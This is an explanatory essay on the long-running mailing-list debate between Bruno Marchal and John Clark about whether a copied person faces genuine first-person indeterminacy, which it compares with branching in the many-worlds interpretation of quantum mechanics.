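# The dispute between Bruno Marchal and John Clark over first-person indeterminacy

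## What were Bruno Marchal and John Clark arguing about?

Bruno Marchal and John K. Clark argued for years on the everything-list, an internet discussion group, about a thought experiment in which a man is copied. A machine in Helsinki scans the man, destroys his body and sends the description to Washington and Moscow, and a machine in each city rebuilds him. Before he presses the button, somebody asks him what he expects to experience. Marchal thinks that if people can survive copying, the man cannot know which city he will find himself in, even if he knows everything about how the machines work. He calls this first-person indeterminacy. Clark thinks the question is meaningless, because once there are two copies, "you" no longer refers to one person.

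Wei Dai announced the list in January 1998 in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* (Dai, 1998). He invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and one of the topics he suggested was how to predict the future. If every possible universe exists, a great many of them presumably contain an exact copy of the reader, which makes it hard to say what "I" will see next.

Marchal, who worked at IRIDIA, a laboratory of the Université de Bruxelles, brought to the list an eight-step argument that he calls the Universal Dovetailer Argument (UDA). In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) summarises its result as "comp → reversal": if people are digital machines, then physics must derive from the psychology of machines, whereas most scientists would expect the psychology to derive from the physics. He does not defend the assumption that people are digital machines or say whether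 he believes it, so a reader who dislikes the conclusion can either reject the assumption or find a faulty step. Clark, a prolific poster who favours the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch), accepted that a person could survive as a copy but said that the third step was faulty.

### Mechanism

The assumption is mechanism, or "comp" for short. Marchal (2004) builds it from three parts in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, a paper he was still referring readers of the list to in 2019.

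The first part is the willingness to say yes to a doctor who offers an artificial brain. This assumes that, at some level of detail, a digital replacement for a person's parts would leave his experience exactly as it was. The level might be neurons, atoms, or something finer. Marchal thinks nobody can ever know which level is right, so the doctor has to bet, and the thought experiments all suppose that he has bet correctly. The second part is Church's thesis, in the form that all universal digital computers can compute the same functions and imitate one another exactly, if speed does not matter. The third is arithmetical realism, the view that statements such as "1+1=2" or "this program will eventually stop" are true or false whatever anyone thinks and whether or not there is a physical universe.

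Step 3 depends on little more than the first part. If a digital description of a man is enough to bring him back, someone could use it twice. The other two parts matter later, when Marchal moves from machines in cities to computations in general.

### The two diaries

Step 1 is science-fiction teleportation, in which one machine scans and destroys the traveller and another, in a different city, rebuilds him from local material. Someone who accepts mechanism has to accept that the traveller survives. In step 2 the receiving machine waits a year before it rebuilds him, and Marchal uses the delay to define two points of view.

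The traveller carries a diary into the machine, which destroys and rebuilds it along with him. The first-person view is what he writes in this diary, and the third-person view is what an observer who stays outside writes in hers. In step 1 the two diaries largely agree. In step 2 she records a year of waiting, but he can't, because he steps out of a windowless box with no sense that time has passed. These definitions involve no theory of consciousness, and anyone can check each view by reading the diaries.

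The traveller is then duplicated. In the 2004 paper he leaves from Brussels, but on the list Marchal usually started from Helsinki, so the person who enters the machine became "the Helsinki man". If asked where he will be afterwards, he can give the third-person answer that anyone who telephones him will be able to reach him in both Washington and Moscow. Marchal accepts that answer as correct, but asks instead where the traveller will feel himself to be, or what he will write in his own diary.

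By then there are two diaries. They are identical until the button is pressed, including whatever prediction the traveller wrote down in Helsinki. After that, one records a door opening on Washington and the other a door opening on Moscow. Neither contains the sentence "I feel myself to be in both cities". The man in Washington may well believe he has a double in Moscow, but he believes it as he would any other news and needs a telephone call to confirm it. Marchal compares the double to a twin who has dropped from the sky.

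The traveller had no reason in advance to think that he would fail to arrive in Washington, or that he would fail to arrive in Moscow. Yet each diary records his arrival in only one city. Marchal concludes that the traveller must admit he cannot predict with certainty how the experiment will turn out for him. This is surprising because the outside observer can predict everything, including that there will be two men, where each will be, and what each will write.

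### The proof by contradiction

In July 2012, Marchal put the step more sharply on the list. He supposed that some algorithm, or even a God, could tell the Helsinki man which of the two outcomes he would experience. If the prediction is Washington, the man in Moscow refutes it, and vice versa. Mechanism counts both men as survivors, so neither can be dismissed. Marchal concluded that no such algorithm exists, and insisted that he had derived the indeterminacy, not assumed it.

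By April 2019 he had turned the argument into a multiple-choice test, with a cup of coffee waiting for each copy. The traveller writes one prediction in his diary before he leaves, and it counts as good only if both copies can later say that it was correct. There are five candidates:

- he will die;
- he will feel himself to be in Washington, drinking coffee;
- he will feel himself to be in Moscow, drinking coffee;
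- he will feel himself to be in both places at once, tasting the two coffees together;
- he will feel himself to be in one city or the other, drinking coffee.

Mechanism rules out the first. The second is false in the Moscow diary, the third in the Washington diary, and the fourth in both. Only the last passes, and Marchal concludes that the traveller can be sure of getting coffee but not whether it will be American or Russian.

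The logic is hard to fault. "I am in Washington" is true in one diary and false in the other, and "I am in Moscow" is the reverse, so no prediction of a single city is true in both. Clark agreed that each copy sees only one city. But the argument depends heavily on the rule that a prediction must be true for both copies. It follows from this rule that no prediction naming one city will be true of two men in different places. To conclude that the traveller is ignorant of something, one must also accept that there was something for him to know. At this point Clark began asking whom the pronouns referred to.

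### Indeterminacy and the probability of one half

The proof in step 3 supports only the claim that the traveller cannot predict which city he will find himself in. That claim is compatible with even odds, some other odds, or no odds at all. People who summarise the step often make the stronger claim that he has a fifty-fifty chance of each city.

In the 2004 paper, Marchal makes both claims but relies more on the uncertainty than on the probability. He argues for the uncertainty first and calls it unavoidable. He then says that, since the two cities could be swapped without the traveller noticing any difference, it is "reasonable to ascribe" a probability of one half to each. He adds that he does this to simplify the presentation, and that at this stage the number might as well measure credibility. In the next step he writes that nobody has given a precise measure of the uncertainty and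 that nobody will, which is odd because he wants to derive physics from it. He claims there only that if the chance is one half in step 3, it must still be one half when one of the copies arrives late.

He does offer two informal reasons for the number, one from betting and one from repetition. For the second, suppose the traveller goes through the machine ten times, with every copy going again each time. There will be 1,024 diaries at the end, and 672 of them will record between four and six arrivals in Washington. With more repetitions, a growing share of the diaries will have Washington for close to half of their arrivals. Most of the copies would say that their history resembled a run of coin tosses. But this gives every diary equal weight, which is roughly the assumption that someone who doubted the one half would want him to justify.

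Marchal knew that the counting could go wrong. In July 2016 he set the list a "holiday exercise" in which the man in Helsinki is duplicated to Washington and Moscow as usual, and then only the Moscow copy is duplicated again, to Sydney and Beijing. The problem was to find the chance, back in Helsinki, of ending up in Sydney. Multiplying one half by one half gives a quarter. Counting the people at the end, one each in Washington, Sydney and Beijing, gives a third, which looks just as natural. Someone could find both calculations unconvincing and still accept that the man in Helsinki cannot say which city he will see. Likewise, an objection to the one half in the original duplication does not count against the indeterminacy, which is what Clark rejected.

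### What depends on step 3

In step 4, Marchal delays one of the two reconstructions and argues that this cannot change what the traveller should expect, since he will not notice the delay. In step 5, the machine leaves the original alive. Marchal admits that his conclusion here is counterintuitive, but argues that a man about to be scanned in Brussels should be just as unsure whether he will find himself still in Brussels or in Amsterdam. In step 6, the reconstruction takes place inside a computer simulation good enough to fool the traveller for a while, and Marchal again argues that his uncertainty is unchanged.

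In step 7 Marchal supposes that the universe is large enough and lasts long enough to run a "universal dovetailer", a program that executes every possible program a little at a time. Every state a person could be in then occurs infinitely often, and what that person will see when he drops a pen depends on an indeterminacy spread over all those copies. In step 8 Marchal removes the assumption of a physical universe. He argues that experience belongs to a type of computation and not to any particular physical activity, so the computations already contained in arithmetic are enough.

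In each of steps 4, 5 and 6, Marchal changes something about the set-up and argues that the traveller is still uncertain. Step 7 then bases physics on this uncertainty, by treating a physical prediction as a statement about which continuation a person should expect among all those the dovetailer generates. If the Helsinki man was never uncertain about anything, these steps lack the premise they depend on.

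This explains why so much of the argument on the list stayed on what Marchal considered the easiest part. In the thread *For John Clark* (Resch, 2013), list member Jason Resch summarized step 3 as the claim that a fully deterministic process can look random from the inside when it duplicates people. Clark replied that of course John Clark doesn't know what John Clark will see next, and "so what?" Resch told him that if he agreed with that much, he should move on to the later steps.

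### What Clark already accepted

Clark never shared the common objection to step 1, that the machine kills the traveller and manufactures an impostor. His posts to the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts of life extension and future technology, made this clear long before he argued with Marchal.

In *Thought Experiments About Copies*, Clark (1996) imagines a perfect duplicate of the Earth, a billion light years away and synchronized with this one. A gunman threatens him here while an identical gunman threatens his double there, and he knows nothing of the other world. One gun fires and the other jams. Clark concludes that nobody has died and that he has only had a terrifying experience. He wrote a comic story the same year and sent it out again in *Re: the Duplication Chamber* (Clark, 2002). Its narrator shoots his double, learns from a videotape that he himself is the copy, and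 decides that this can't make any difference because he feels just the same.

The posts of June 2001 are more direct. Clark (2001), in *Re: duplicates are the "same"?*, was answering a correspondent who had said that a duplicate is not much more than an identical twin. He replied that his twin does not remember being him, but his duplicate does. He said that a person is an adjective and not a noun, a way that matter behaves when it is organised in a certain way. He also said that talk about the position of a mind made no sense to him, and compared it to asking where "fast" exists. Someone with this view of minds is likely to be suspicious of a question about which city he will be in. However, Marchal's question is about what the traveller will see and write down, which has an answer for each copy.

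Nine days later, in the same discussion, Clark (2001) responded to a scale of attitudes to copying that Lee Corbin had drawn up from thirty years of disputes about identity. Clark had no objection to a machine taking him apart as long as it put him back together. He thought insisting on the same atoms was superstition: "Atoms are generic, they have no scratches on them." Backups were useful if they were up to date. One attitude on the scale was to anticipate the future experiences of only one of your duplicates, and Clark wrote that he saw no reason to be limited to one. This was three years before the 2004 paper, but it is very close to the later disagreement about Marchal's traveller, who expects to see exactly one city and wonders which.

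Both men accepted that the traveller survives, that neither copy has a better claim than the other to be him, and that memory connects them to Helsinki. Clark also considered inner experience important, and in his reply to Resch he called subjectivity "the most important thing in the universe". They disagreed about whether computation needs matter, but that bears on the later steps, since step 3 involves ordinary machines in ordinary cities.

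### When the exchange began

Marchal (2001) was defending his dovetailer on the everything-list by January 2001, in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*. Clark was posting there by May 2012, at first about other things. Replying to Lokshin (2012) in *free will and mathematics*, he objected that nobody could explain what "free will" meant. By June, his habit of asking for a definition before he would debate anything was familiar to other posters. Brent Meeker, posting as meekerdb (2012) in *Autonomy?*, joked that Clark's refusal to understand what anybody meant by "free will" was one thing in the world that was strictly determined.

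Marchal and Clark were arguing over step 3 by 5 July 2012, and may have started earlier. On that date, another member who replied to Marchal's proof by contradiction was already considering "John's description" of the situation after copying. In September 2019, in the thread *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA* (2019), Marchal and Clark disputed whether the physicist Sean Carroll accepted the step, and Clark complained that Marchal had not read Carroll's book.

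## Why did Clark say that Marchal's question had no answer?

Clark accepted every physical detail of the experiment, but he objected that Marchal kept saying what the question was about and never said precisely what it was. By 2019 he had made the same objections so often that he had begun to announce Marchal's replies in advance. Most of his case is quoted in two posts that Marchal wrote that spring. In March Marchal answered him line by line. In April he quoted Clark's next post but answered only its opening remark, with a long explanation of the experiment. The tone was poor on both sides. Clark called the question gibberish, and Marchal told him that nobody else had a problem with it.

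### "You" and "the"

Clark's most frequent objection concerns grammar. "You" and "the first-person experience" each refer to one thing while there is one man in Helsinki, but after the copying there are two men, each with his own experience. In March, Marchal (2019) asked Clark to prove his claim that a world with people-duplicating machines contains no such thing as "THE first person experience". The following month, Marchal (2019) quoted Clark's tongue-in-cheek proof, which was that "the" is singular, "copy" implies two, and two is greater than one.

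Marchal had suggested that the traveller might say he would be duplicated, was certain to taste coffee, and could not be sure whether it would be Russian or American. Clark counted five uses of "I" in Marchal's sentence and asked whether "the" experience was the one in Moscow or the one in Washington. He argued that Marchal should stop saying "the" if he meant both, and that the pronoun referred to nothing if he meant neither.

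Marchal answered part of this. In the 2013 thread that Resch started, Clark described him as asking, after the duplication, for the probability that "you" will see this or that. Marchal called this description wrong and even nonsensical. In his version, the Helsinki man makes the prediction in Helsinki, while there is only one of him, and the copies just check it, so there is no doubt about whom Marchal is addressing.

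A question about what somebody will see assumes a single observer, but after the duplication there are two. Marchal says that under mechanism people can be duplicated like amoebas. Suppose an amoeba is about to divide, and its two successors will drift to opposite sides of the dish. If a biologist asks where it will be tomorrow, everyone knows which amoeba he means, but nobody can answer by naming just one side.

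Marchal replied that this describes the copies from outside, whereas he had asked about "the fate of a person, as seen from its own personal perspective". The machine duplicates that perspective, but each copy still experiences only his own, as the two diaries show.

Clark also said in 2013 that he had no objection to probability where it was appropriate, but objected to using it to assign identity. Marchal answered that he never assigned any identity. He added that even a man who throws dice has to remain himself to win or lose, though people usually leave that assumption unstated. This is true, but dice are an imperfect comparison because the gambler is one man before and after the throw, while according to mechanism the Helsinki man remains himself in both of his copies.

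### Two definitions of the Helsinki man

Clark then asked what "the Helsinki man" means once the experiment is over, and considered two definitions. If the Helsinki man is anybody who remembers being the Helsinki man yesterday, two people qualify. One sees Moscow and the other sees Washington, so the Helsinki man sees two cities, "provided that 1 + 1 = 2". If he is only the man who was in Helsinki yesterday, he is "dead as a doornail", because yesterday does not exist today. Clark thought that only a fool would use the second definition, since it would mean that everybody dies a billion times a second even without a machine.

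Marchal replied that if the Helsinki man dies in the duplication, he also dies when a surgeon gives him a digital brain, and mechanism is false. He raised the same objection when Clark remarked that nobody in Helsinki would have a first-person experience the next day. Neither reply weakens Clark's position much. Clark had brought up the definition under which the man dies in order to dismiss it, and his remark about Helsinki is true because the traveller would have left the city by then.

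Clark's other posts that year also count against the charge. In July, in an exchange that Marchal (2019) quoted, Clark argued that everybody has already survived a kind of brain transplant, because the atoms in a person's brain are not the ones that were there last year, and so nobody has reason to fear another. He said he would say yes to the doctor without waiting for a proof. Marchal's main reservation was that such a proof is impossible.

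This leaves the definition by memory. Marchal accepted that the Helsinki man is the one who remembers having been in Helsinki and pushing the button, but he rejected the conclusion that this man sees two cities, because no person sees two at any moment. He thought Clark was switching between the body and what Marchal called the "soul". In Marchal's view, the body gets to two cities in the third-person sense, but every first person sees only one. Clark agreed that each individual saw only one city, and said that each was only half of the Helsinki man. Marchal objected that nobody had been cut in half, and that duplicating a man does not divide him.

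Marchal and Clark were using "sees two cities" in different ways. A family with a son in Washington and a daughter in Moscow can say that it has seen both places, although no member of the family has. Clark's claim about the Helsinki man is true in this sense. Marchal was denying that anyone has a single experience of both cities, but Clark had never claimed that anyone does. In the same post, Marchal wrote that the Helsinki man will be both the Washington man and the Moscow man, and that everybody had known this from the start. Some years earlier, Marchal (2013) had agreed that no theory can attach a person to one psychological or physiological continuity. He and Clark do not seem to disagree about any fact concerning the Washington man or the Moscow man.

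Clark's usage has a drawback, however. If the Helsinki man is afterwards a pair of people, then there is nothing it is like to be him, because a pair has no single experience. A traveller who wants to prepare for what he will find outside the box gets an answer about the pair instead.

### "Nothing more to predict"

According to Clark, everyone in Helsinki correctly predicted that the Moscow man would see only Moscow, that the Washington man would see only Washington, and that both would have first-person experiences. He asked Marchal, "Exactly what was NOT correctly predicted yesterday in Helsinki?" When Marchal challenged him to produce an algorithm if he thought there was no indeterminacy, Clark said he would first have to know what the algorithm was supposed to do.

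Marchal accepted all of these predictions but added that each copy finds himself in a single city, which he could not have named in his diary before he left.

Part of Clark's prediction is almost uninformative. "The Moscow man" means whichever man arrives in Moscow, so predicting that he will see Moscow is like predicting that the winner of a race will win. The prediction as a whole does have content, because the machine might have failed and left no man in Moscow. The comparison with a race also has a limit. A gambler doesn't know which horse fits the description "the winner" until the race settles it, whereas in Clark's view no later event settles whether the Helsinki man is "the Moscow man" or "the Washington man", because both descriptions fit him.

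This is hard to reconcile with what he told Resch in 2013, that John Clark doesn't know what John Clark is going to see next. He said then that he could see no difference between first-person uncertainty and the ordinary kind. He pointed out that even a fully determined Newtonian system can be unpredictable, because it may act before anyone finishes the calculation. Marchal replied that this was true but not relevant. He was right, because in Helsinki there is enough time to finish the calculation. If Clark really doesn't know what he will see next, he needs another explanation for his uncertainty. If there is nothing more to predict, it is unclear what he doesn't know.

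### No right answer in hindsight

In September 2019, in the thread *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*, Clark imagined somebody asking, a day later, what the Helsinki man should have answered. He said it isn't obvious whom the question was directed to or what the correct answer would have been. He had made a similar point in April, when he said that there was only one man in Helsinki, so nobody could have pointed to two people there and told one that he would see Moscow and the other that he wouldn't.

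This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on how words are defined. Ordinary ignorance about the future is temporary. Once a coin has landed, everybody can agree on what the guess should have been. But after the duplication, the man in Washington thinks that the diary should have said "Washington" and the man in Moscow thinks that it should have said "Moscow", though both mean the same line, written by one man before he was duplicated.

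Marchal complained in the September thread that Clark dropped the distinction between first-person and third-person views every time he criticised the step. In March, when Clark said that there was still no way to tell even after the experiment, Marchal had accused him of denying consciousness to both copies. Each copy can tell where he is. But by Marchal's own test, in which both copies must confirm a prediction, "Washington" and "Moscow" were both wrong, and they remain wrong however long anyone waits. So Marchal must also accept that there was no single city the Helsinki man should have written down. He takes this as proof that the outcome was unpredictable, while Clark takes it as proof that nobody had asked a proper question.

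### The coffee argument

In July 2015 Marchal tried to avoid the problem with pronouns by asking about something that happens to both copies. Each copy gets a cup of coffee on arrival, and somebody asks the man in Helsinki how strongly he expects to be drinking coffee after he pushes the button (Marchal, 2015). Clark said that if both get the coffee, then "I" would expect to get it, whatever "I" precisely meant. Marchal asked whether he therefore agreed that the probability was one. Clark replied "OK I guess" and added that it was a pretty dull thought experiment.

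Marchal then argued that Clark had to accept two more results by the same rule. The rule comes from modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which describes the ways things might go as "worlds". Two worlds are accessible from the man's state in Helsinki, meaning that they continue that state. In one he arrives in Washington, and in the other he arrives in Moscow. A statement has probability one in Helsinki if it is true in every accessible world and there is at least one such world.

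The second condition rules out the case in which the machine destroys the man and never rebuilds him. He would then have no continuations, so any claim would be true in "every" one of them, and he could be certain both of getting coffee and of getting none.

Applied to the two diaries, the rule works out as follows.

| Statement | Washington diary | Moscow diary | Status in Helsinki |
|---|---|---|---|
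| I am drinking coffee | true | true | probability one |
| I am in Washington or I am in Moscow | true | true | probability one |
| I am in Washington and in Moscow | false | false | probability zero |
| I am in Washington | true | false | neither certain nor excluded |

Marchal concluded that the traveller can predict with certainty that he will be standing in front of one door with one definite city behind it, and that he will have no clue which city it is. Clark had the background to follow this. When Marchal recommended Raymond Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* as an introduction to the modal logic he uses, Clark said he had read it decades before and loved it.

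The derivation is sound, and it would be odd for Clark to accept the first line of the table and refuse the second. But his stated reason for accepting the first line was that the referent of "I" makes no difference to it. That is also true of the second and third lines, but the fourth depends on which man is meant. Clark can therefore accept the whole table and say that the fourth line is what happens whenever someone uses an ambiguous name. Suppose a school has two pupils called Anna, one in the choir and one in the orchestra. "Anna is in the choir or the orchestra" is true whichever girl the speaker means, but "Anna is in the choir" is true of only one of them. A teacher who knows both girls can ask "which Anna?" without being ignorant of anything.

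Marchal reads the fourth line as a gap in what the traveller knows. The rule can't show which reading is right, because it only sorts statements by whether they hold in all, some or none of the continuations.

The zero in the third line also does not refute Clark's claim that the Helsinki man sees two cities. He sees Washington in one continuation and Moscow in another, which is all the claim requires. The table excludes only a continuation in which he sees both.

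### A prediction that both copies can confirm

In his five-option question of April 2019, Marchal applied the same rule to the prediction in the traveller's diary. By that rule, the correct prediction is that the traveller will have coffee in "one city or the other". Marchal had eliminated the alternatives in much the same way in 2001, in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, where the options were Washington, Moscow, both and nowhere.

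Clark's own prediction was not among the five. Suppose the traveller writes that the man who arrives in Washington will see only Washington, that the man who arrives in Moscow will see only Moscow, and that each will remember writing this. Both copies can confirm it, so it passes the test. It is also more informative than Marchal's winning prediction, "one city or the other", which would still be true if the machine rebuilt the man in only one city, chosen by a coin toss. Clark's prediction would be false in that case.

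Marchal could object that Clark's sentence belongs in the outside observer's diary, because it doesn't contain the word "I". To exclude the sentence, he would have to require the prediction to be about what "I" will experience. The both-copies test can't justify that requirement, so he would need another reason for it, such as a reason to think that a man who knows all about both copies still doesn't know something about himself.

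In 2013, Resch offered an argument for the traveller's uncertainty. Suppose nobody tells the traveller whether the machine sends him to one city at random or rebuilds him in both. However many trips he makes, he can't tell from what he sees which kind of machine it is, provided he never meets a copy. With the random machine he is plainly uncertain where he will end up, so Resch thought it made sense for him to be uncertain with the duplicating machine too. This explains well why the copies' memories would look like a record of chance, but it is less persuasive about the man in Helsinki, because Marchal's traveller knows which kind of machine he is using.

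Marchal gave another reason in the same thread. He wrote that if he can be sure today that he will be uncertain about a result tomorrow, then he is in doubt about it today. Each copy will stand in a closed box for a moment, not knowing which city is outside, but the principle fails in ordinary cases. A passenger who has memorised the timetable of a windowless van can be sure that he will lose track of time and wonder which town he is passing through, even though he knows everything about the route before he sets off.

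The passenger can say which town he will be in at noon, but the Helsinki man can't name one city. He is ignorant only if there is one city he should have named. In April 2019 Marchal defined a person at a given time by the contents of the diary he can take out of his bag and read aloud. By this definition there is one person in Helsinki and two afterwards, and both later diaries begin with the full text of the Helsinki diary. Nothing in the Helsinki diary or the outside observer's diary marks the Helsinki diary as the beginning of the Washington diary rather than the Moscow one.

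Marchal might be content with that. He called his result indeterminacy, and he told the list in 2013 that it was objective, in the sense that everyone who reasons about the case will agree on it. He doesn't obviously need a hidden fact about where the traveller is going. But in the same post he gave the objective answer as 50%, and a 50% chance normally means that either of two things could happen but only one will, whereas in the duplication both always happen.

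## Is being copied different from branching in many-worlds quantum mechanics?

Clark favoured the many-worlds interpretation, in which people split all the time. His opponents thought this settled the dispute, because if a physicist can be unsure which result he will see even though every result occurs, then the man in Helsinki can be unsure which city he will see.

In quantum mechanics, an electron can be in a superposition, which is a combination of states such as "spin up" and "spin down". A physicist who measures the spin sees only one of them. On the usual textbook account, the measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into a single result. In Hugh Everett's version, there is no collapse. The physicist becomes part of the superposition, which then contains one physicist who has seen "up" and another who has seen "down", each in a branch with its own surroundings. An equation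 determines how the entire superposition develops, so nothing happens by chance.

Resch opened his October 2013 thread with remarks by Everett. Everett called the complete theory "quite objective and deterministic", but said it was probabilistic on the subjective level, because no observer can make better predictions than the uncertainty principle allows. At a conference in Cincinnati, he described an observer who makes a long series of measurements. By the end there are many observers, each with a record of one definite and apparently random sequence of results, much like Marchal's diaries.

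### The charge of inconsistency

Resch asked Clark why subjective indeterminacy arises in many-worlds but not in step 3. Quentin Anciaux, another member of the list, was blunter in Resch's thread. He said that Clark gives himself a 50% chance of seeing "up" when he is about to measure a spin, and never asks who "you" is. Anciaux told Clark to accept a probability in both cases or reject it in both.

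Marchal used a cinema screen to compare the two. Suppose a machine copies a viewer 24 times a second for ninety minutes, each time putting one copy in front of every possible pattern of black and white on a screen of 161.8 million pixels. Between them, the copies will see every black-and-white film the screen could show. In the quantum version, each pixel measures a photon in an equal superposition and turns white or black according to the result, so if Everett is right, every film again has a viewer, without a copying machine. Marchal asked what the viewer should expect in each case. Most of the copies will report static, and a viewer in front of the quantum screen would surely expect static too.

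The charge is serious because many-worlds explains unpredictability by the splitting of the observer, and Marchal's machine splits him too. Supporters of many-worlds have no other explanation. The theory contains no chance, and missing information can't be the cause, because an observer who knew the entire wave function (the mathematical description of all the branches) still couldn't name the result he was about to see.

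Anciaux had left Clark the option of rejecting uncertainty in both cases. Chris Peck did so in the same thread, but Clark did not.

### Deterministic but unpredictable

Clark told Resch that he didn't know what he would see next in Marchal's teleporter experiment, Everett's theory, any other interpretation of quantum mechanics or classical physics, and his "so what?" applied to all of them. Brent Meeker pointed out that, if so, the uncertainty was the same in the teleporter as in many-worlds, which he thought was all Marchal wanted to show.

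Resch answered that ordinary uncertainty goes away when someone knows the whole system and how it will develop, but first-person uncertainty does not. Clark repeated his point that a deterministic system can be unpredictable, and on 19 October he added a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules, to his Newtonian example. Newton would have understood everything in it, yet the only way to find out whether it will ever stop may be to watch it, possibly forever. Anciaux replied that he didn't care, because they were talking about duplication and the spin of an electron.

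The Turing machine example fails for the same reason as the Newtonian one. Someone who wonders whether the machine will stop doesn't know what it will do, but everyone in Helsinki knows what Marchal's machines will do.

### Eight forks and 256 copies

On 29 October 2013 Resch tried to make the point with a computer program. A conscious AI lives in a simulated field and is looking at a ball. A note beside the ball fully describes what will happen at noon. The process that runs the simulation will fork, or split into two identical copies, called the parent and the child. The ball will then turn red in the parent and blue in the child. A second later both processes will fork again, and so on, until eight rounds of forking have produced 256 copies of the simulation.

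Each copy of the AI remembers a different sequence of eight colours. The sequences divide up as follows.

| Colours in the sequence | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| eight of one colour | 2 |
| seven of one and one of the other | 16 |
| six and two | 56 |
| five and three | 112 |
| four of each | 70 |

Only two of the 256 copies see the ball keep one colour throughout. Most see it change back and forth with no obvious pattern, and 182 see red three to five times. The AI could work out this table before noon, but it still couldn't say whether the ball would be red or blue after the next fork, because one copy will see red and the other will see blue.

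Two days later Resch adapted his comparison between a duplicating teleporter and a random one. In test A the simulation forks eight times, as before. In test B nobody copies the AI, and a random number generator outside the simulation picks the colour each time. Resch asked whether an AI that went through both tests could tell which came first. He was pleased that this version contained no pronouns for Clark to object to.

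Clark agreed that the AI couldn't tell, and that in both tests it "doesn't know what it is going to see next". He thought this was an everyday fact that needed no elaborate thought experiment. He wrote that first-person indeterminacy was the ordinary kind, which "Og the caveman" had discovered, and that it was "a bit of a letdown" after the big build-up.

He also said the AI is ignorant because somebody outside the simulation had decided that the 256 copies would see different sequences, and a simulated physicist couldn't predict that decision from the simulated laws of physics. This explanation works for test B, in which the colours depend on a generator that the AI can't inspect. It doesn't work for the program with the note, because the AI has read the decision (red for the parent, blue for the child) and has nothing left to find out from outside the simulation.

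### Did Clark accept step 3?

Six years later, in *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA*, Clark called the step "not just wrong but silly". Resch asked whether he was wrong or silly when he accepted it in 2013. Clark said that depended on what "it" was, and he wanted the exact quotation with enough context to show who had failed to make a prediction and what the correct prediction would have been. Resch answered that Halloween would mark six years since Clark agreed with step 3 and called it a let-down.

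Clark denied this with an expletive, reposted what he said was his entire 2013 message about Og the caveman, and stood by every word of it. Resch was right that Clark had used the word "letdown", but they disagreed about whether the message amounted to accepting step 3.

Clark could fairly say that he had agreed to less than Resch supposed. Someone can accept that the AI can't tell copying from a random generator, which is a claim about its memories, without thinking that Marchal's question in Helsinki means anything. In 2019 Clark congratulated Resch on avoiding pronouns and said that this was why Resch's thought experiment, unlike Marchal's, hadn't produced gibberish. But he added that "the first person" would still be the wrong phrase for test A, because there are lots of first persons.

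But in the 2013 message, Clark also wrote that the copied AI doesn't know what it will see next. This is about what the AI can predict beforehand, and it is very close to Marchal's conclusion. Clark seems to have accepted that conclusion for an AI and a ball, thought it trivial, and kept rejecting the question Marchal used to reach it. Marchal took the repost as agreement. He objected that Og the caveman had never considered self-duplication, and told Clark to move on to step 4.

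### What the physicist should have said

On 23 September 2019 Clark conceded that nobody can say which one thing they will see after the universe splits, "for exactly the same reason" that nobody can answer Marchal's question. But he still treated the two cases differently, because he thought his complaint about hindsight applied only to the Helsinki man. If somebody asks a physicist the day after the split what he should have predicted, it is obvious whom the question addresses and what the right answer was.

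Clark is right about what the people involved would find obvious. When the universe splits, the questioner splits too. In one branch the questioner faces a physicist who saw "up", and everyone in the laboratory agrees that "up" was the right prediction, while in the other branch everyone agrees on "down". After Marchal's duplication, a single questioner can telephone both copies and hear both answers.

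However, the physicist made only one prediction before the split, and the people in the two branches would correct it in opposite ways. Their disagreement is the same as the one between the two diaries, except that people in different branches can never meet to discuss it.

A small change to Marchal's experiment makes the difference disappear. Suppose a friend steps into the machine with the traveller, so that a copy of the friend also arrives in each city, and suppose nobody in one city can contact the other. The next day, each friend sees only one traveller and has no doubt about whom he is talking to. The pair in Washington agree that the diary should have said "Washington", and the pair in Moscow agree that it should have said "Moscow". Both of Clark's conditions now hold for anyone the travellers can talk to. Yet the traveller himself has gone through the same thing as before. If the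 question he was asked in Helsinki was gibberish when he travelled alone, it is hard to see how bringing a friend could give it a meaning.

Resch's program already works this way, because each fork copies the whole field and anyone else standing in it. Marchal calls this the "first person plural". When a group goes through the duplication together, its members continue to agree about what happened. He thinks quantum mechanics duplicates people in groups like this, which would explain why physicists in the same laboratory report the same result.

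When Resch asked what was so special about duplicating universes, Clark replied that somebody outside the simulation can observe it, whereas by definition nobody is outside the multiverse. This difference is real, but it concerns only the programmer, because the AI knows just as much about the next colour whether or not she looks at the output. A many-worlds supporter can also talk about both physicists without standing outside the multiverse, and does so whenever he explains the theory.

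Clark also gave the example of a uranium atom. Nobody can be certain today whether it will decay tomorrow, he argued, but everybody will know the day after tomorrow, whereas nobody will ever know the answer to Marchal's question. This describes the atom as if there were only one world. On the many-worlds interpretation, the atom decays in some branches and not in others, and an observer finds out which kind of branch he is in. The man who opens his door and sees Moscow finds out something similar.

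Clark's argument does explain why people in a branching universe can go on using "you" as they always have: they never meet a second person the word could refer to. People in a world with copying machines would, and they would probably need new names. But this difference is in how people would talk after the split. Before it, "what you will see tomorrow" could refer to either of two outcomes, in the laboratory as in Helsinki.

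### Weights and branches

Probability gives a better reason for distinguishing the two cases. Marchal's quantum screen was a favourable example because each pixel was equally likely to turn black or white, but quantum probabilities are often unequal.

Suppose a physicist prepares ten electrons so that each has a 90% chance of being measured as "up". There are 1,024 possible sequences of results, and if Everett is right, some observer records each one. If every sequence counted equally, a typical observer would see about five ups. In real experiments the typical number is about nine. Quantum mechanics accounts for this by giving the branches different weights, and the 11 sequences with nine or ten ups have about 74% of the total weight.

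Anciaux had this in mind when he told Peck it was a mistake to assume every future has the same measure. Resch made a similar point with a block of uranium-238. In some branches every atom decays within the next second, but nobody would say they were 100% likely to see it.

Marchal's two reconstructions have no such weights. An operator could imitate the weights by building nine men in Washington and one in Moscow, but this would not persuade Clark. He held that duplicating a brain does not produce a second mind until something differs between the two, so he would count the nine men in Washington as one mind for as long as they saw the same things.

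Clark could therefore have said that a spin has a 50% chance of being "up", because the theory supplies the number and experiments confirm it, but that the two cities have no probabilities. This position would have been consistent and a good answer to Anciaux, who had framed the charge in terms of probability, but it would not have answered Resch, who had asked only why there is uncertainty in one case and not in the other.

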